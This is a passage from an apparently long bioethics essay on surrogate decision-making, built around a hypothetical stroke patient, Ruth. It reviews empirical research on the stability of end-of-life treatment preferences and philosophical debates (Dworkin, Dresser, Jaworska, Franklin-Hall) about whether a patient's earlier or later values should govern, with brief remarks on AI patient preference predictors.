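Johansson and Broström helped develop the indeterminacy argument but did not give up on the standard. Their paper *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment* (2014) defends it against three objections based on empirical research. Because of the indeterminacy argument, though, anyone who uses the standard must supply the missing conditions or explain why they aren't needed.

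### Replacing the imagined choice with a life she valued

The endorsed life approach, on which a surrogate promotes the life the patient valued, does not require most of the conditions. Ruth's sister does not have to decide how lucid or calm the imagined Ruth is, because she is looking for values Ruth actually had.

The approach also lets a surrogate set aside choices that the patient would have disowned, as with the patient who regretted her fear of needles. Phillips and Wendler use this point to argue against Daniel Brudney, who thinks surrogates should try to continue the life the patient actually led. They describe a man who loved his family but became angry under the stress of medical decisions, ignored their interests and always apologised afterwards. A surrogate who continued his life as he led it would have to ignore his family's interests again.

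Broström distinguishes standards for judging whether a decision is good from standards used as tools for reaching one. Phillips and Wendler judge a decision by the life Ruth endorsed, and they keep the question of what she would choose as a tool. It is a useful rule of thumb because most people choose in line with what they value.

The difficulty returns with Ruth, who seems to have endorsed an independent life at 45 and a life of garden and grandchildren at 66. Phillips and Wendler tell surrogates to disregard values that they know the patient abandoned while competent. Even if they are right to favour later values, which is disputed, nobody knows whether Ruth abandoned her earlier values. If the letter meant only that a mild stroke had not spoiled her life, she may never have given up either commitment, and the feeding tube would serve only one of them while conflicting with the other.

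Phillips and Wendler can accept this, since they allow that several options may fit a patient's values. They see no point in predicting which socks a patient who has lost capacity would have picked. The comparison is uncomfortable when one option is death, but the reasoning may still hold. If both decisions about the tube fit the life Ruth valued, her sister has not missed the right one and may choose either, which is probably easier to live with than believing she guessed.

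### Treating the choice as a disposition

Andersson and Johansson keep the imagined choice but treat it as one the patient is disposed to make even while unconscious, roughly as a glass sitting on a shelf is fragile. They start from the philosopher Hawkins's principle that something is good for a person only if she responds positively to it, or would if she were aware of it. Hawkins adds that the person must experience it at some point. So an unconscious patient who will wake can have interests now because of how she would respond.

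Andersson and Johansson then argue that a patient who would have interests in how her life goes as a whole, if she were conscious, would also be able to make choices, and so has a dispositional capacity for choice. Since this argument doesn't require her to have been conscious before, they extend substituted judgment to newborns who will become conscious. They deliberately exclude patients who will never wake, so the account would not cover Ruth if her doctors expected her to remain unconscious permanently.

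Their argument may well show that it makes sense to speak of such a patient's choice, but not what that choice is. Just as a glass may break when dropped on stone but not on carpet, Ruth may be disposed to refuse the tube if asked in one frame of mind and to accept it in another, and her sister still has to choose between those answers.

The problem is worse for patients who have never chosen anything. Andersson and Johansson imagine a surrogate who recommends withdrawing treatment from a premature infant with Down syndrome, arguing that the infant would not want a life that also included chronic pain and severe disabilities. Nothing about this infant's outlook supports the claim. She is relying on what she thinks anyone would want, much as the courts did when they asked about any reasonable lunatic.

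Basing the choice on what Ruth will say when she wakes would tilt it towards treatment, because she could wake and answer only if she received the tubes, and by then she would be living with the disability.

### Asking which possible world is nearest

The possible-worlds version seems to determine which of the two Ruths decides. The nearest world in which Ruth can consent is probably one where the second stroke did a little less damage. The person choosing is then Ruth at 71, a few days after a stroke, perhaps frightened and exhausted. The closeness of her world to ours does not by itself give her decision more authority than the one Ruth would have made a month earlier.

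Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, make a general criticism that applies here. They grant that appealing to possible worlds may avoid the logical problem, but argue that existing versions of this approach rest on too little understanding of why substituted judgment matters morally. They think recognising its moral basis could change what we assume about accuracy.

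Broström sketches such a basis in his thesis. The point, as with the mourners who choose a hymn, is to show respect, here by taking the patient's outlook seriously and interpreting it charitably. Some specifications would be disrespectful, presumably including Ruth at her most despondent. Her sister need not settle every remaining detail, and an honest mistake about Ruth's choice would not in itself harm Ruth. Broström finds this more convincing for patients in a persistent vegetative state than for those who are expected to regain capacity. That seems right, since a patient who recovers will have to live with the decision and may care a great deal whether she would have made it herself.

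Wrigley (2011), in *The Problem of Counterfactuals in Substituted Judgement Decision‐Making*, is more pessimistic. He argues that we often cannot determine whether these claims about imagined choices are true, and that we are under strong pressure to be charitable and accept many of them. In Ruth's case, if her sister says that Ruth would have refused and one of her children says that she would have accepted, each can describe a version of Ruth for whom the claim is true, and a charitable listener would have to agree with both, even though the claims conflict.

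### Why the answer is usually "it depends"

So far the imagined Ruth has answered yes or no. The bioethicist Robert Truog objects to asking for that kind of answer. He and the palliative care doctor R. Sean Morrison wrote an editorial responding to *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a study of models that predict whether Swiss survey respondents would want resuscitation. They objected that such predictions make resuscitation "a binary choice, regardless of context", as quoted in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* (Belanger, 2025). When asked whether a patient would want it, they wrote, the answer in almost all real cases is "it depends". Truog told Belanger that his own choice might depend on his prognosis, the financial consequences and what his children thought.

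A surrogate can handle the first two by making the question more specific. Ruth might accept a breathing tube for a week to see whether she improves, but refuse one she would need for the rest of her life. She might accept months of care at home if the family could pay for it, but not if it meant selling her daughter's house. These answers do not conflict because they apply to different circumstances, and her doctors and family can find out which ones she is in. *Patient preference predictors revisited* similarly treats the neglect of setting, timing and relationships as a design problem in software for patients with severe acute brain injury.

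The views of a patient's children are harder to supply. If Ruth could speak, she would probably talk to her children before deciding. They might plead with her, or tell her they could manage, and she might change her mind halfway through. To work out what Ruth would choose, her sister would have to imagine that conversation, including her own part in it. The sister's hopes for Ruth would then be part of the evidence for what Ruth wants.

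Emily Moin, an intensive care physician, told Belanger that such decisions are "dynamically constructed and context-dependent". If people partly construct their preferences while deciding, someone who never faced the decision may have had no preference about it. This goes further than Truog's point, because a person whose answer depends on the circumstances can still have a settled answer for each set of circumstances.

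### A hidden answer and no single answer

Suppose Ruth told a neighbour last spring that she would accept a feeding tube for as long as she could recognise her grandchildren, and nobody has thought to ring the neighbour. Ruth had a view about her present situation, but her family does not know it. Better evidence would help, whether from a phone call or from software that searched her messages. People usually have this difficulty in mind when they say surrogates cannot know what a patient would want.

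Suppose instead that Ruth's sister had a perfect record of Ruth's life and a machine that could simulate her at any age without error. The machine would show Ruth refusing the tubes before her first stroke and accepting them after years of disability, and both results would be correct. More data could make each simulation more detailed, but her sister would still need a moral argument about which Ruth's answer should count.

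Even after someone had made that choice, the question would sometimes have no single answer. Ruth at 70, calm and fully informed, might be so evenly torn that her decision would depend on which doctor spoke to her. A system that predicted "refuse" would then report a settled choice she did not have.

In one extreme case, John Storar, a 52-year-old with a mental age of about 18 months, was receiving blood transfusions for terminal bladder cancer when his mother asked a court to stop them. The trial judge found "clear and convincing evidence" that Storar would prefer to stop if he were able to decide. Nagasawa uses the case to argue that determining what a patient would choose is sometimes impossible, not just difficult. Storar had never formed a considered view about medical treatment, so anyone who imagines him able to decide has to invent most of the person making the decision.

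Indeterminacy does no harm when every reasonable specification gives the same answer. If Ruth's doctors were sure that she would never regain awareness, the Ruth who dreaded dependence would refuse the tubes, and the Ruth who lived for her grandchildren might well refuse too, because she could no longer know they were there. Her sister would have to choose between the two Ruths only with the prognosis of some years awake but dependent. She could narrow the gap between them by finding out how disabling the first stroke was and what Ruth's days were like when she wrote the letter. If the two Ruths still disagreed after that, further evidence about Ruth might not reduce the disagreement.

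## How far values and treatment choices change over time

Ruth made her remark 26 years ago and wrote her letter five years ago. How likely she is to have changed her mind since then depends on whether we mean her values or her treatment choices. The same values can lead to different choices when the prognosis changes, so evidence that people change their treatment choices doesn't show that they change their values. People can also keep making the same choice after their values change. For example, Ruth could stop caring much about independence and still refuse a feeding tube because she hated hospitals.

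### Treatment preferences

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed 59 studies that asked people about end-of-life care more than once. Only 24 had enough data to calculate how many preferences stayed the same, and in 17 of those, more than 70 per cent did. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, write that "only 70%" of preferences are stable, apparently based on this review. But most of the 24 studies exceeded 70 per cent, and the review gave no average because the studies differed too much in their questions, intervals and definitions of stability.

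In one of the longer comparisons, *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2022) examined the answers of about 600 older Americans who took part in a national survey in both 2012 and 2018. They said whether they would accept treatment to prolong life if they were seriously ill, near death, and either severely disabled or in severe pain. Eighty-six per cent gave the same answer both times about disability, and 76 per cent did about pain.

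These percentages make people look more consistent than they are. In the survey as a whole, about 84 per cent refused treatment in the disability scenario each time. If people had answered at random in those proportions, their two answers would have matched about 73 per cent of the time (0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16). The observed 86 per cent is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Chance agreement also raises the score of a predictor tested against such answers.

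People who refused treatment in 2012 were the most likely to give the same answer six years later. In the disability scenario 92 per cent of them did, and in the pain scenario 86 per cent did. If the 600 people were typical of the whole survey, only about half of those who wanted treatment in 2012 still wanted it in 2018.

Marsha Wittink and colleagues found a similar imbalance among 818 doctors, with an average age of 69, questioned in 1999 and again in 2002. According to the medical journal NEJM, the doctors had to imagine permanent brain damage that left them unable to recognise people or speak intelligibly, but with no terminal illness. Medical Xpress' *End-of-life preferences appear to remain stable as health declines* (2008) reports that only 41 per cent of those who wanted the most aggressive care in 1999 still wanted it three years later. Yet this group grew from 12 to 14 per cent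 of the doctors, so about two-thirds of its 2002 members must have joined since 1999. Doctors without a living will or a power of attorney were twice as likely to move into it. Declining health made no difference in either direction.

In a smaller Spanish study, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 85 people aged 65 or over gave their treatment preferences for six kinds of illness, then gave them again 18 months later. Eighty-six per cent did not change their preferences. Illness and the death of a relative affected stability, but a hospital stay did not.

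The highest figures for stability, from the Netherlands, are also the least convincing. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 5,700 people with advance directives every 18 months. Of those who had been through an illness, a bereavement or another major event, about 97 per cent reported that their views had stayed the same or grown stronger. Most participants belonged to a right-to-die association, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most people. The researchers also relied on participants to notice changes in their own views and did not compare their successive answers.

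People may not notice that their treatment choices have changed. *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions* describes an experiment in which participants made hypothetical treatment decisions twice, four weeks apart, after researchers had put them in a good or bad mood. Those in a bad mood the second time changed more of their decisions. Negative mood was also associated with false memories of their earlier decisions.

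### What more frequent questions reveal

The psychologist Peter Ditto and his colleagues interviewed 401 people over 65 once a year for three years. Eighty-eight of them spent more than 48 hours in hospital during that time and gave an extra interview, on average two weeks after going home. In that interview they wanted less life-sustaining treatment than before, especially less resuscitation and artificial feeding. By the next annual interview, several months later, their wishes were almost the same as before their hospital stay.

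The annual interviews alone would have missed this dip. If Ruth's sister had asked her about feeding tubes two weeks after the first stroke, Ruth might have refused them and then changed her mind within the year.

A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), found much less stability than Auriemma's did. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients in total. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed a treatment preference, a preferred place of death or a broader goal of care. Goals were no more stable than preferences.

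The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable if she changes her answer even once during a study, and some studies asked as many as seven times. Suppose each patient has a 15 per cent chance of changing her answer between one interview and the next. After two interviews, 15 per cent will have changed. After seven, there have been six chances to change, and about 62 per cent will have done so at least once (1 − 0.85⁶), even though each answer still has an 85 per cent chance of being the same at the next interview. Among the 15 better studies, Murali and colleagues found that the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions, though they call this analysis exploratory.

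For a surrogate who knows only the patient's latest statement, the more useful figure is the chance that it still holds. That chance can be fairly high even if the patient has changed her mind before. Reviews can also differ in how stable they make the same results sound. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* cites a 2022 study by Campos and colleagues as evidence of considerable shifts over time, while Murali and colleagues cite it for the finding that fewer than a quarter of patients changed their goals over six years.

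Researchers agree less about whose preferences change. Auriemma and colleagues found steadier preferences among seriously ill patients than among older people without serious illness. Preferences were also steadier among people with more education and those who had planned their care in advance. Murali and colleagues found no clear effect of planning, and no study in their review linked age or sex to change. Health, mood and how well patients understood their prognosis did seem to matter. In one trial, heart failure patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive care.

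There is better evidence that refusals stay steady. The American survey, the doctors' responses and Auriemma's review all show this, although one small study in Murali's review suggests the opposite. A surrogate probably has more reason to trust an old refusal than an old acceptance. This helps Ruth's sister only a little, because Ruth never refused a particular treatment.

### The wish to go on living

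A patient's will to live can rise and fall even while her view of feeding tubes stays the same. Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to mark the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day throughout their hospital stay. The median change was under 10 millimetres, whether the marks were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours, 49 over a week and 68 over 30 days.

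So even a patient whose will to live was usually steady could see it rise or fall by a third of the scale between morning and evening. The 30-day figure needs some caution because it must come from patients who stayed longer than the average, which PsychiatryOnline gives as 22 days. The 168 patients were also only 29 per cent of those admitted, and the rest were too ill, too confused or unwilling to take part.

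Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general well-being were the main predictors of the will to live, and their relative importance changed over time. Doctors can often treat the first three. Brendel told the Harvard Gazette that depression is common in some cancers and that people tend to change their minds about ending their lives once treatment relieves their symptoms.

Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, collected daily ratings of will to live for 30 days from 107 palliative care inpatients in Portugal and Spain. They fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings. By this measure, will to live was consistently strong in 54 per cent of patients, moderate in 17 per cent and weak in 4 per cent. It declined in 22 per cent and grew in 3 per cent. A straight line shows the general direction but smooths out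 the kind of swings that Chochinov and colleagues measured, so a patient who alternated between wanting to live and wanting to die could count as steady.

These patients were rating their current lives. In an earlier study, Lisa Lockhart, Ditto and others asked 50 older people which conditions would be worse than death, which is closer to the judgment Ruth's relatives need. They asked each person twice, 5 to 16 months apart, about conditions that included coma, confinement to bed and being unable to communicate by any means. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* reports that for four of the five most severe conditions, a quarter to a third of those who first rated the condition worse than death later rated it better than death. The longer the gap between interviews, the more judgments changed.

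That is a lot of change within 16 months on such a grave question. But the sample was small, and no participant was in the condition they were asked about. Some of the change may reflect how hard it is to imagine being in a coma or unable to communicate at all.

### Adapting to disability

People with severe disabilities often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger called this the "disability paradox". They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to severe disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The interviews did not directly measure whether people's ratings had changed, because they took place only after people had become disabled.

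People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but cannot speak or move, and usually communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Bruno, Bernheim and Ledoux (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association, and 91 replied. Of the 65 who gave enough information about their quality of life, 72 per cent said they were happy.

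Unhappy people may have been less likely to answer. Medical Xpress' *'Locked-in' patients happier than thought* (2011) reports that two-thirds of those who replied had a partner and lived at home, and 70 per cent had religious beliefs. Patients living alone or in institutions might have answered differently, and people who had refused ventilation and died could not answer. But even if every member who did not reply was unhappy, the 47 happy respondents (72 per cent of 65) were still 28 per cent of the 168 members invited, and they were happy in a condition that many people would expect to find unbearable.

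Some happy patients did not want every treatment. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that 58 per cent of the 65 patients did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and 7 per cent wanted euthanasia. At least 30 per cent must therefore have been happy and have declined resuscitation. A relative could easily be wrong to assume that a contented patient would want her life prolonged.

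Bruno and colleagues found more unhappiness among people who had lived with locked-in syndrome for a shorter time. They suggested that well-being may take up to a year to settle, and that requests for assisted suicide are valid only after patients have had that time. The pattern fits gradual adaptation, but it would also appear if the unhappiest patients died sooner or left the patient association.

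Following the same people avoids some of this difficulty. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) compared the answers 39 patients gave in 2007 and 2013. Nearly three-quarters reported a stable or better quality of life, and the severity of their physical disability in 2007 did not predict their quality of life six years later. Patients who had since developed chronic pain or needed a new feeding or breathing tube did not differ significantly from the rest. With only 39 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and it left out anyone who had died. A later review, *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), reports that patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives tend to assume.

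Critics of such findings suspect that people adapt by expecting less. A woman who once wanted to travel, work and look after her family may call her life good because a visit and a clean bed are now all she hopes for. The scale that Bruno and colleagues used partly guards against this, because patients rated their present well-being on a range from the worst period they had ever known to the best period of their lives before the illness. Imperfect memory can make the contrast with their earlier lives seem smaller. But the patients were still critical of parts of their present lives. While 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships, 40 per cent were dissatisfied with their social participation, and only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they considered important.

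*Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* distinguishes how a person judges her life from how it feels from moment to moment. The standards she judges by may change after an injury, as the critics suspect. Pleasant experience depends less on those standards, and a patient may have plenty of it while rating her life poorly. A surrogate who considers only the patient's earlier standards could miss that pleasant experience.

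In a 2005 study, Jason Riis and colleagues gave 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people handheld computers that prompted them to record their mood many times during a week. The patients were about as happy as the healthy people, who had expected dialysis to make them much less happy. The patients also wrongly thought they would have been much happier had they never fallen ill.

People on dialysis can do far more than Ruth can now, so her sister cannot infer from these results how Ruth feels. But the results do show that it is risky to rely on what a healthy person imagines about illness, including what Ruth imagined at 45. It is a separate, moral question whether the view she might reach after adapting should override her earlier one.

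Adaptation also does not show that anyone's ultimate goals have changed. Ruth could have been content after her first stroke and still have cared about independence as much as before.

### General values, and predicting one's own change

Psychologists who study general values usually ask people to rate the importance of things such as security, achievement, tradition and helping others. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years. Those who rated a value more highly than other people mostly continued to do so. Vecchione and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and Change of Basic Personal Values in Early Adulthood*, followed 270 Italians from about age 20 to 28 and also found considerable stability in how people's ratings compared with one another's, although the average importance of some values shifted.

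Researchers measure this kind of stability with a correlation between the first and second sets of ratings, which can be high even when many people's ratings have changed. If everyone's rating of independence fell by one point, the correlation would be perfect. With a correlation of 0.7 and the same spread of ratings each time, the spread of individual changes is about three-quarters as large as the spread of ratings between people (√(2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77). Some of that change would be noise from the questionnaire, since people do not give exactly the same answers twice even when their values have not changed.

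Three or eight years is also much shorter than the 21 years between Ruth's remark and her letter. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tried to cover longer spans without following people for years. They questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, the first group reported more change than the second predicted. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people underestimate how much they will change.

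The study mostly compared different people, for example by testing whether 30-year-olds expected less change than 40-year-olds remembered. If the 40-year-olds exaggerated how much they had changed, the gap would appear even if the 30-year-olds had predicted perfectly. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule this out for personality with a separate study that had measured the same people about ten years apart, and the actual change was similar to the change people remembered. They also asked about things that are easier to recall, such as a favourite band or a best friend, and found the same gap. The evidence on values still relies on people's memories of how much they changed.

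There is also a statistical objection. Suppose a woman knows her concern for tradition will probably change, but not in which direction. If it is equally likely to rise or fall by two points, her best single prediction is her present rating. Ten years later her rating will have moved two points, yet her prediction was not a mistake. A questionnaire that asks people to predict their future ratings cannot easily distinguish this sensible guess from a belief that they will stay the same.

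The study therefore gives some reason to doubt people who are sure they will never change, but it does not show how much their values will change. In medicine the more specific problem is projection bias, the tendency to assume that present preferences will persist when health, mood or understanding of the prognosis changes. Murali and colleagues cite it as one reason patients' recorded wishes go out of date.

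### How little anyone has measured about ultimate goals

In the American and Spanish studies, roughly a seventh to a quarter of older people changed their answers about treatment over periods of 18 months to six years. Within months, a quarter to a third of Lockhart's participants no longer considered some conditions worse than death. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often people change what they want for its own sake.

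Researchers have seldom studied how people's values change over time. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) found 39 studies of how older people's wishes about the last year of life develop. The studies measured preferences in 48 ways. Of these measures, 26 concerned treatments, four concerned general goals of care and one concerned spiritual preferences. Only two of the studies specifically recruited people over 80. All but one of the studies of general goals gave people a list of goals to rate, which left them little room to name their own, such as seeing a grandchild start school.

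Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different?*, also note that the field concentrates on treatments, and they set out to follow the wider values of older people living at home. *Exploring Health Care Decison-Making of Older Adults* describes a study that asked people to choose the five values that most influenced their medical decisions, then followed up with them seven years later. This is close to what Ruth's sister would want to know, but the study had only 21 participants.

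*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks, with 82 taking part at the start and 64 at each of the two later interviews. Participants rated the importance of six goals. Ratings for extending life were the least stable, with 61 per cent of participants consistent throughout. At least 80 per cent were consistent on each of the other five goals, including 86 per cent on remaining independent.

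That last figure alone gives Ruth's sister only limited support for relying on the remark Ruth made at 45, because it covers 24 weeks rather than 26 years, and because people could rate as many goals as important as they liked. At the first interview, 86 per cent rated independence as important and 77 per cent said the same of supporting those close to them. At least 63 per cent must have rated both as important, and their ratings do not show which goal they would have given up for the other. Ruth might have rated both as important at 45 and again at 66.

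## Which period of a person's life should count

Suppose Ruth's sister finds out how the remark and the letter fit together, and it turns out that Ruth changed her mind. Her first stroke was serious enough that she needed help to wash and dress for months, and she came to think she had been wrong at 45 to dread being dependent. At 45 she would have refused a feeding tube that offered some years awake but dependent, but at 66 she would have accepted it, and she had capacity at both ages. Her sister needs a rule for choosing between the two ages, and philosophers have proposed several, mostly in a long argument about dementia.

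### Margo and the whole of a life

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin framed that argument. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he pointed out that we can think of someone with dementia as she is today or as a person whose whole life is ending in dementia, and that these two views can conflict about what is in her interests. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he argued for considering the whole life, using the case of Margo. Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, describes her as a sociable middle-aged woman with advancing dementia who clearly enjoyed her life. Dworkin supposes that years earlier, while she had capacity, Margo signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed Alzheimer's disease. If she now catches pneumonia, her doctors must decide whether to give her antibiotics.

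Dworkin thinks they should not. He distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. Critical interests come from a person's judgments about what makes her life good. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins (2014) gives the example of a young man who wants to teach because he thinks teaching is a noble profession that suits his temperament. If he never taught, he would have missed something that mattered to him, however much he enjoyed himself.

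As Hawkins reconstructs the argument, Dworkin assumes that critical interests matter more than experiential ones and that someone at Margo's stage has only experiential interests left. He also holds that a critical interest can be satisfied without the person ever feeling satisfied, so it doesn't matter that Margo can no longer appreciate the purpose of her directive. On these assumptions, letting her die is best for her, not just something her doctors owe to her past autonomy. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, Dworkin thought that ignoring her directive would be crueller than letting her die, even though she is happy.

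Byers traces part of the argument's appeal to the idea that a life, like a story, needs a fitting ending. She finds a similar idea in Norman Cantor, who wants people to remember the personality he has deliberately cultivated, and who would let people use directives to have food and fluids stopped once their dementia reached a stage they had chosen. Byers accepts that shaping one's life is worthwhile, but she denies that this makes the contentment of someone with dementia nearly worthless, or that dementia retroactively spoils what the person valued before. The second denial seems right, since a long marriage is not made worse by the widow later forgetting it.

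Dworkin favoured Margo's earlier values, but he did not think that earlier values win when a person had capacity in both periods. If they did, Ruth would not get a feeding tube. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, reads him as saying that a life has integrity when someone lives by her current view of what suits it, given how she has lived so far. Ruth had capacity at 66. If her letter was a judgment about what made her life good, it expressed a critical interest, as her earlier remark did, and the more recent one counts. If she only meant that she was having a pleasant summer, the letter expressed an experiential interest and the remark still applies. Which reading is right depends largely on the word "enough", which sounds more like a judgment of her life than a report of her mood, so Dworkin's view probably favours the tube.

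### The patient as she is now

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees with Dworkin. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. One of her reasons, which Byers reports, is that nobody can know before developing dementia how it will change what they value, so the directive was never properly informed. Another reason comes from an earlier article, quoted by Franklin-Hall, in which she held that patients' interests depend on their present physical and mental capacities, and that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients.

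Hawkins, whose account of welfare Andersson and Johansson borrowed, imagines a case in which Dresser's first reason has little force. Rupina knew a lot about Alzheimer's disease when she wrote her directive, including that some patients are happy. She simply did not like the thought of her life ending with a period of dementia. Now she has the disease, is content most of the time, and has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks that if Rupina caught pneumonia, antibiotics would be best for her.

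Hawkins argues that satisfying Rupina's old wish is not good for her just because she formed it as an autonomous adult, since having the authority to decide for yourself does not make your decisions good for you. People can act on values they have thought about carefully and find, by their own lights, that they are no better off or even worse off. Hawkins also argues that even if an early death would make Rupina's life as a whole better, considered as an object, that is never in itself a reason to bring the death about for Rupina's sake. These arguments concern only welfare, and Hawkins leaves open whether respect for Rupina might still require her doctors to follow the directive.

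Franklin-Hall's Mr Amato is a harder case for anyone who counts only a patient's present outlook. He has Alzheimer's disease and has lived fairly contentedly in a care home for two years. His children learn that he walks around the common areas half-dressed and has hardly any privacy in his room. The administrators say he doesn't seem to mind, so it is easiest not to worry about it. But Mr Amato used to think propriety and privacy were integral to living with dignity. If only his present outlook counts, he has lost nothing. His children find that hard to accept, and many readers will too. Someone who agrees with Dresser could still say that the staff owe him privacy, whether or not it does him any good.

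Under this rule, neither the remark nor the letter counts as an instruction. Ruth's sister would ask what the coming years would be like for Ruth, including whether she would enjoy the visits, how much the tube would bother her, and whether she would often be frightened. If Ruth will be awake and reasonably comfortable, that is a reason to use the feeding tube, but if she will never regain awareness, it is hard to see what present or future interest the tubes would serve.

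But Ruth may be less like Margo than she seems, because nobody can tell how much she still understands. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* discusses patients who show no response but are covertly aware. If they still have beliefs and desires about how their lives should go, deferring to the decisions and values they expressed in the past would be a mistake. Deciding by Ruth's present values might therefore mean relying on values she cannot express. Her sister would then have to use the letter after all, as evidence of what Ruth values today.

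### Patients who still value things

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska agrees with Dworkin that values matter more than passing pleasures. But in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, she disputes his premises that people with dementia can no longer generate critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy.

The answer depends largely on what valuing requires. Dworkin thought it required a view of one's life as a whole, which Alzheimer's disease destroys fairly early. Franklin-Hall explains that Jaworska required much less. On her account, a person who values something must be able to say something about what makes it good and to recognise that better reasons could change her mind. She will usually also feel pride or shame about it. Many people in the middle stage of the disease can still value their immediate concerns in this way, even if they could not describe their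 life as a whole. In later work Jaworska required only caring, which takes a strong and lasting emotional attachment but no judgment that the thing is good.

Franklin-Hall uses the example of Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and has been giving family heirlooms to neighbours and friends with obvious joy. Keeping the heirlooms in the family used to mean a lot to her. On Jaworska's later view, Ms Bell still cares about making people happy, so her family should follow her present outlook rather than her old wish. They should return to her former values only when she can no longer care about anything in this way.

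Franklin-Hall finds it strange that a person's former values should carry no weight while she can still value or care about anything at all, then come into force when she loses that ability. He would judge each value separately. If she can still understand what she used to value, and why, she is answerable for having given it up, and her change of mind stands. If she can no longer understand it, she has not revised it, and it remains her "last authentic verdict" on that subject even while she goes on caring about simpler things. Ms Bell's giving away the heirlooms could count as a change of mind only if she understood why they once mattered to her. Franklin-Hall developed the rule for everyday cases like hers, and says it bears on life-and-death decisions without settling them.

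It works fairly well for Ruth. At 66 she could understand why she had dreaded dependence at 45. If she reconsidered and decided she had been wrong, she revised the value, and her sister should set the remark aside. But if the first stroke had been mild and the subject had never come up, the remark would still be her last judgment about dependence, and the letter would be her last judgment about what made life good. Her sister would have to weigh them, because neither would override the other.

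Jaworska's approach is less definite. If Ruth can still value or care about things, her sister should follow those attitudes as far as she can detect them. If Ruth cannot, her sister has to rely on Ruth's earlier attitudes, but it is not obvious how far back to look. Franklin-Hall notes the same difficulty for dementia. Using the values a person held before the disease is more intuitive, but using the last things she cared about during it fits the reasoning better.

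### Why the latest values should count

When someone changes her mind, most of us follow her latest wishes without thinking about it, as when a new will replaces an old one. It is less clear why later wishes should count for more than earlier ones.

Part of the reason is that people change, so a statement from five years ago is better evidence of a patient's present values than one from 26 years ago. But this reason applies only when we don't know whether the patient changed, and we are now supposing that Ruth's sister knows Ruth did.

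Ruth's experience is another reason to favour the letter. By 66 she had needed help with washing and dressing, while at 45 she was probably guessing what that would be like. Her earlier remark would have been well informed too if she had spent her forties nursing a paralysed husband, so this reason does not depend on the letter being more recent. A person's last months of capacity can also be a bad time to consult her, because illness may have made her confused or despondent. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a defence of the P4, allows for this problem by aiming at a patient's deeper preferences and values and discounting choices that come from weakness of will or a temporary emotional state.

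The best reason to favor a person's later values over her earlier ones is probably that people have the authority to change their minds. If Ruth had needed a feeding tube at 66, her doctors would have asked her, and nobody could have overruled her by quoting what she said at 45. Losing capacity five years later does not make her earlier statement binding again. This reason applies only if Ruth actually reconsidered, because someone who drifts away from an old commitment without noticing has not used her authority to revise it.

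Marija Kirjanenko's 2025 commentary describes a hypothetical patient, Stephan, whose wishes a surrogate or a computer could easily get wrong. He has sepsis from a diabetic foot ulcer and is too confused to decide about an amputation. His doctor is considering a P4 that would use his emails and online posts. Stephan once posted that he would rather be dead than immobile, but he has since found new joy in life. A system that treated all his words alike might give the old posts as much influence as the later change, or more if he wrote many of them.

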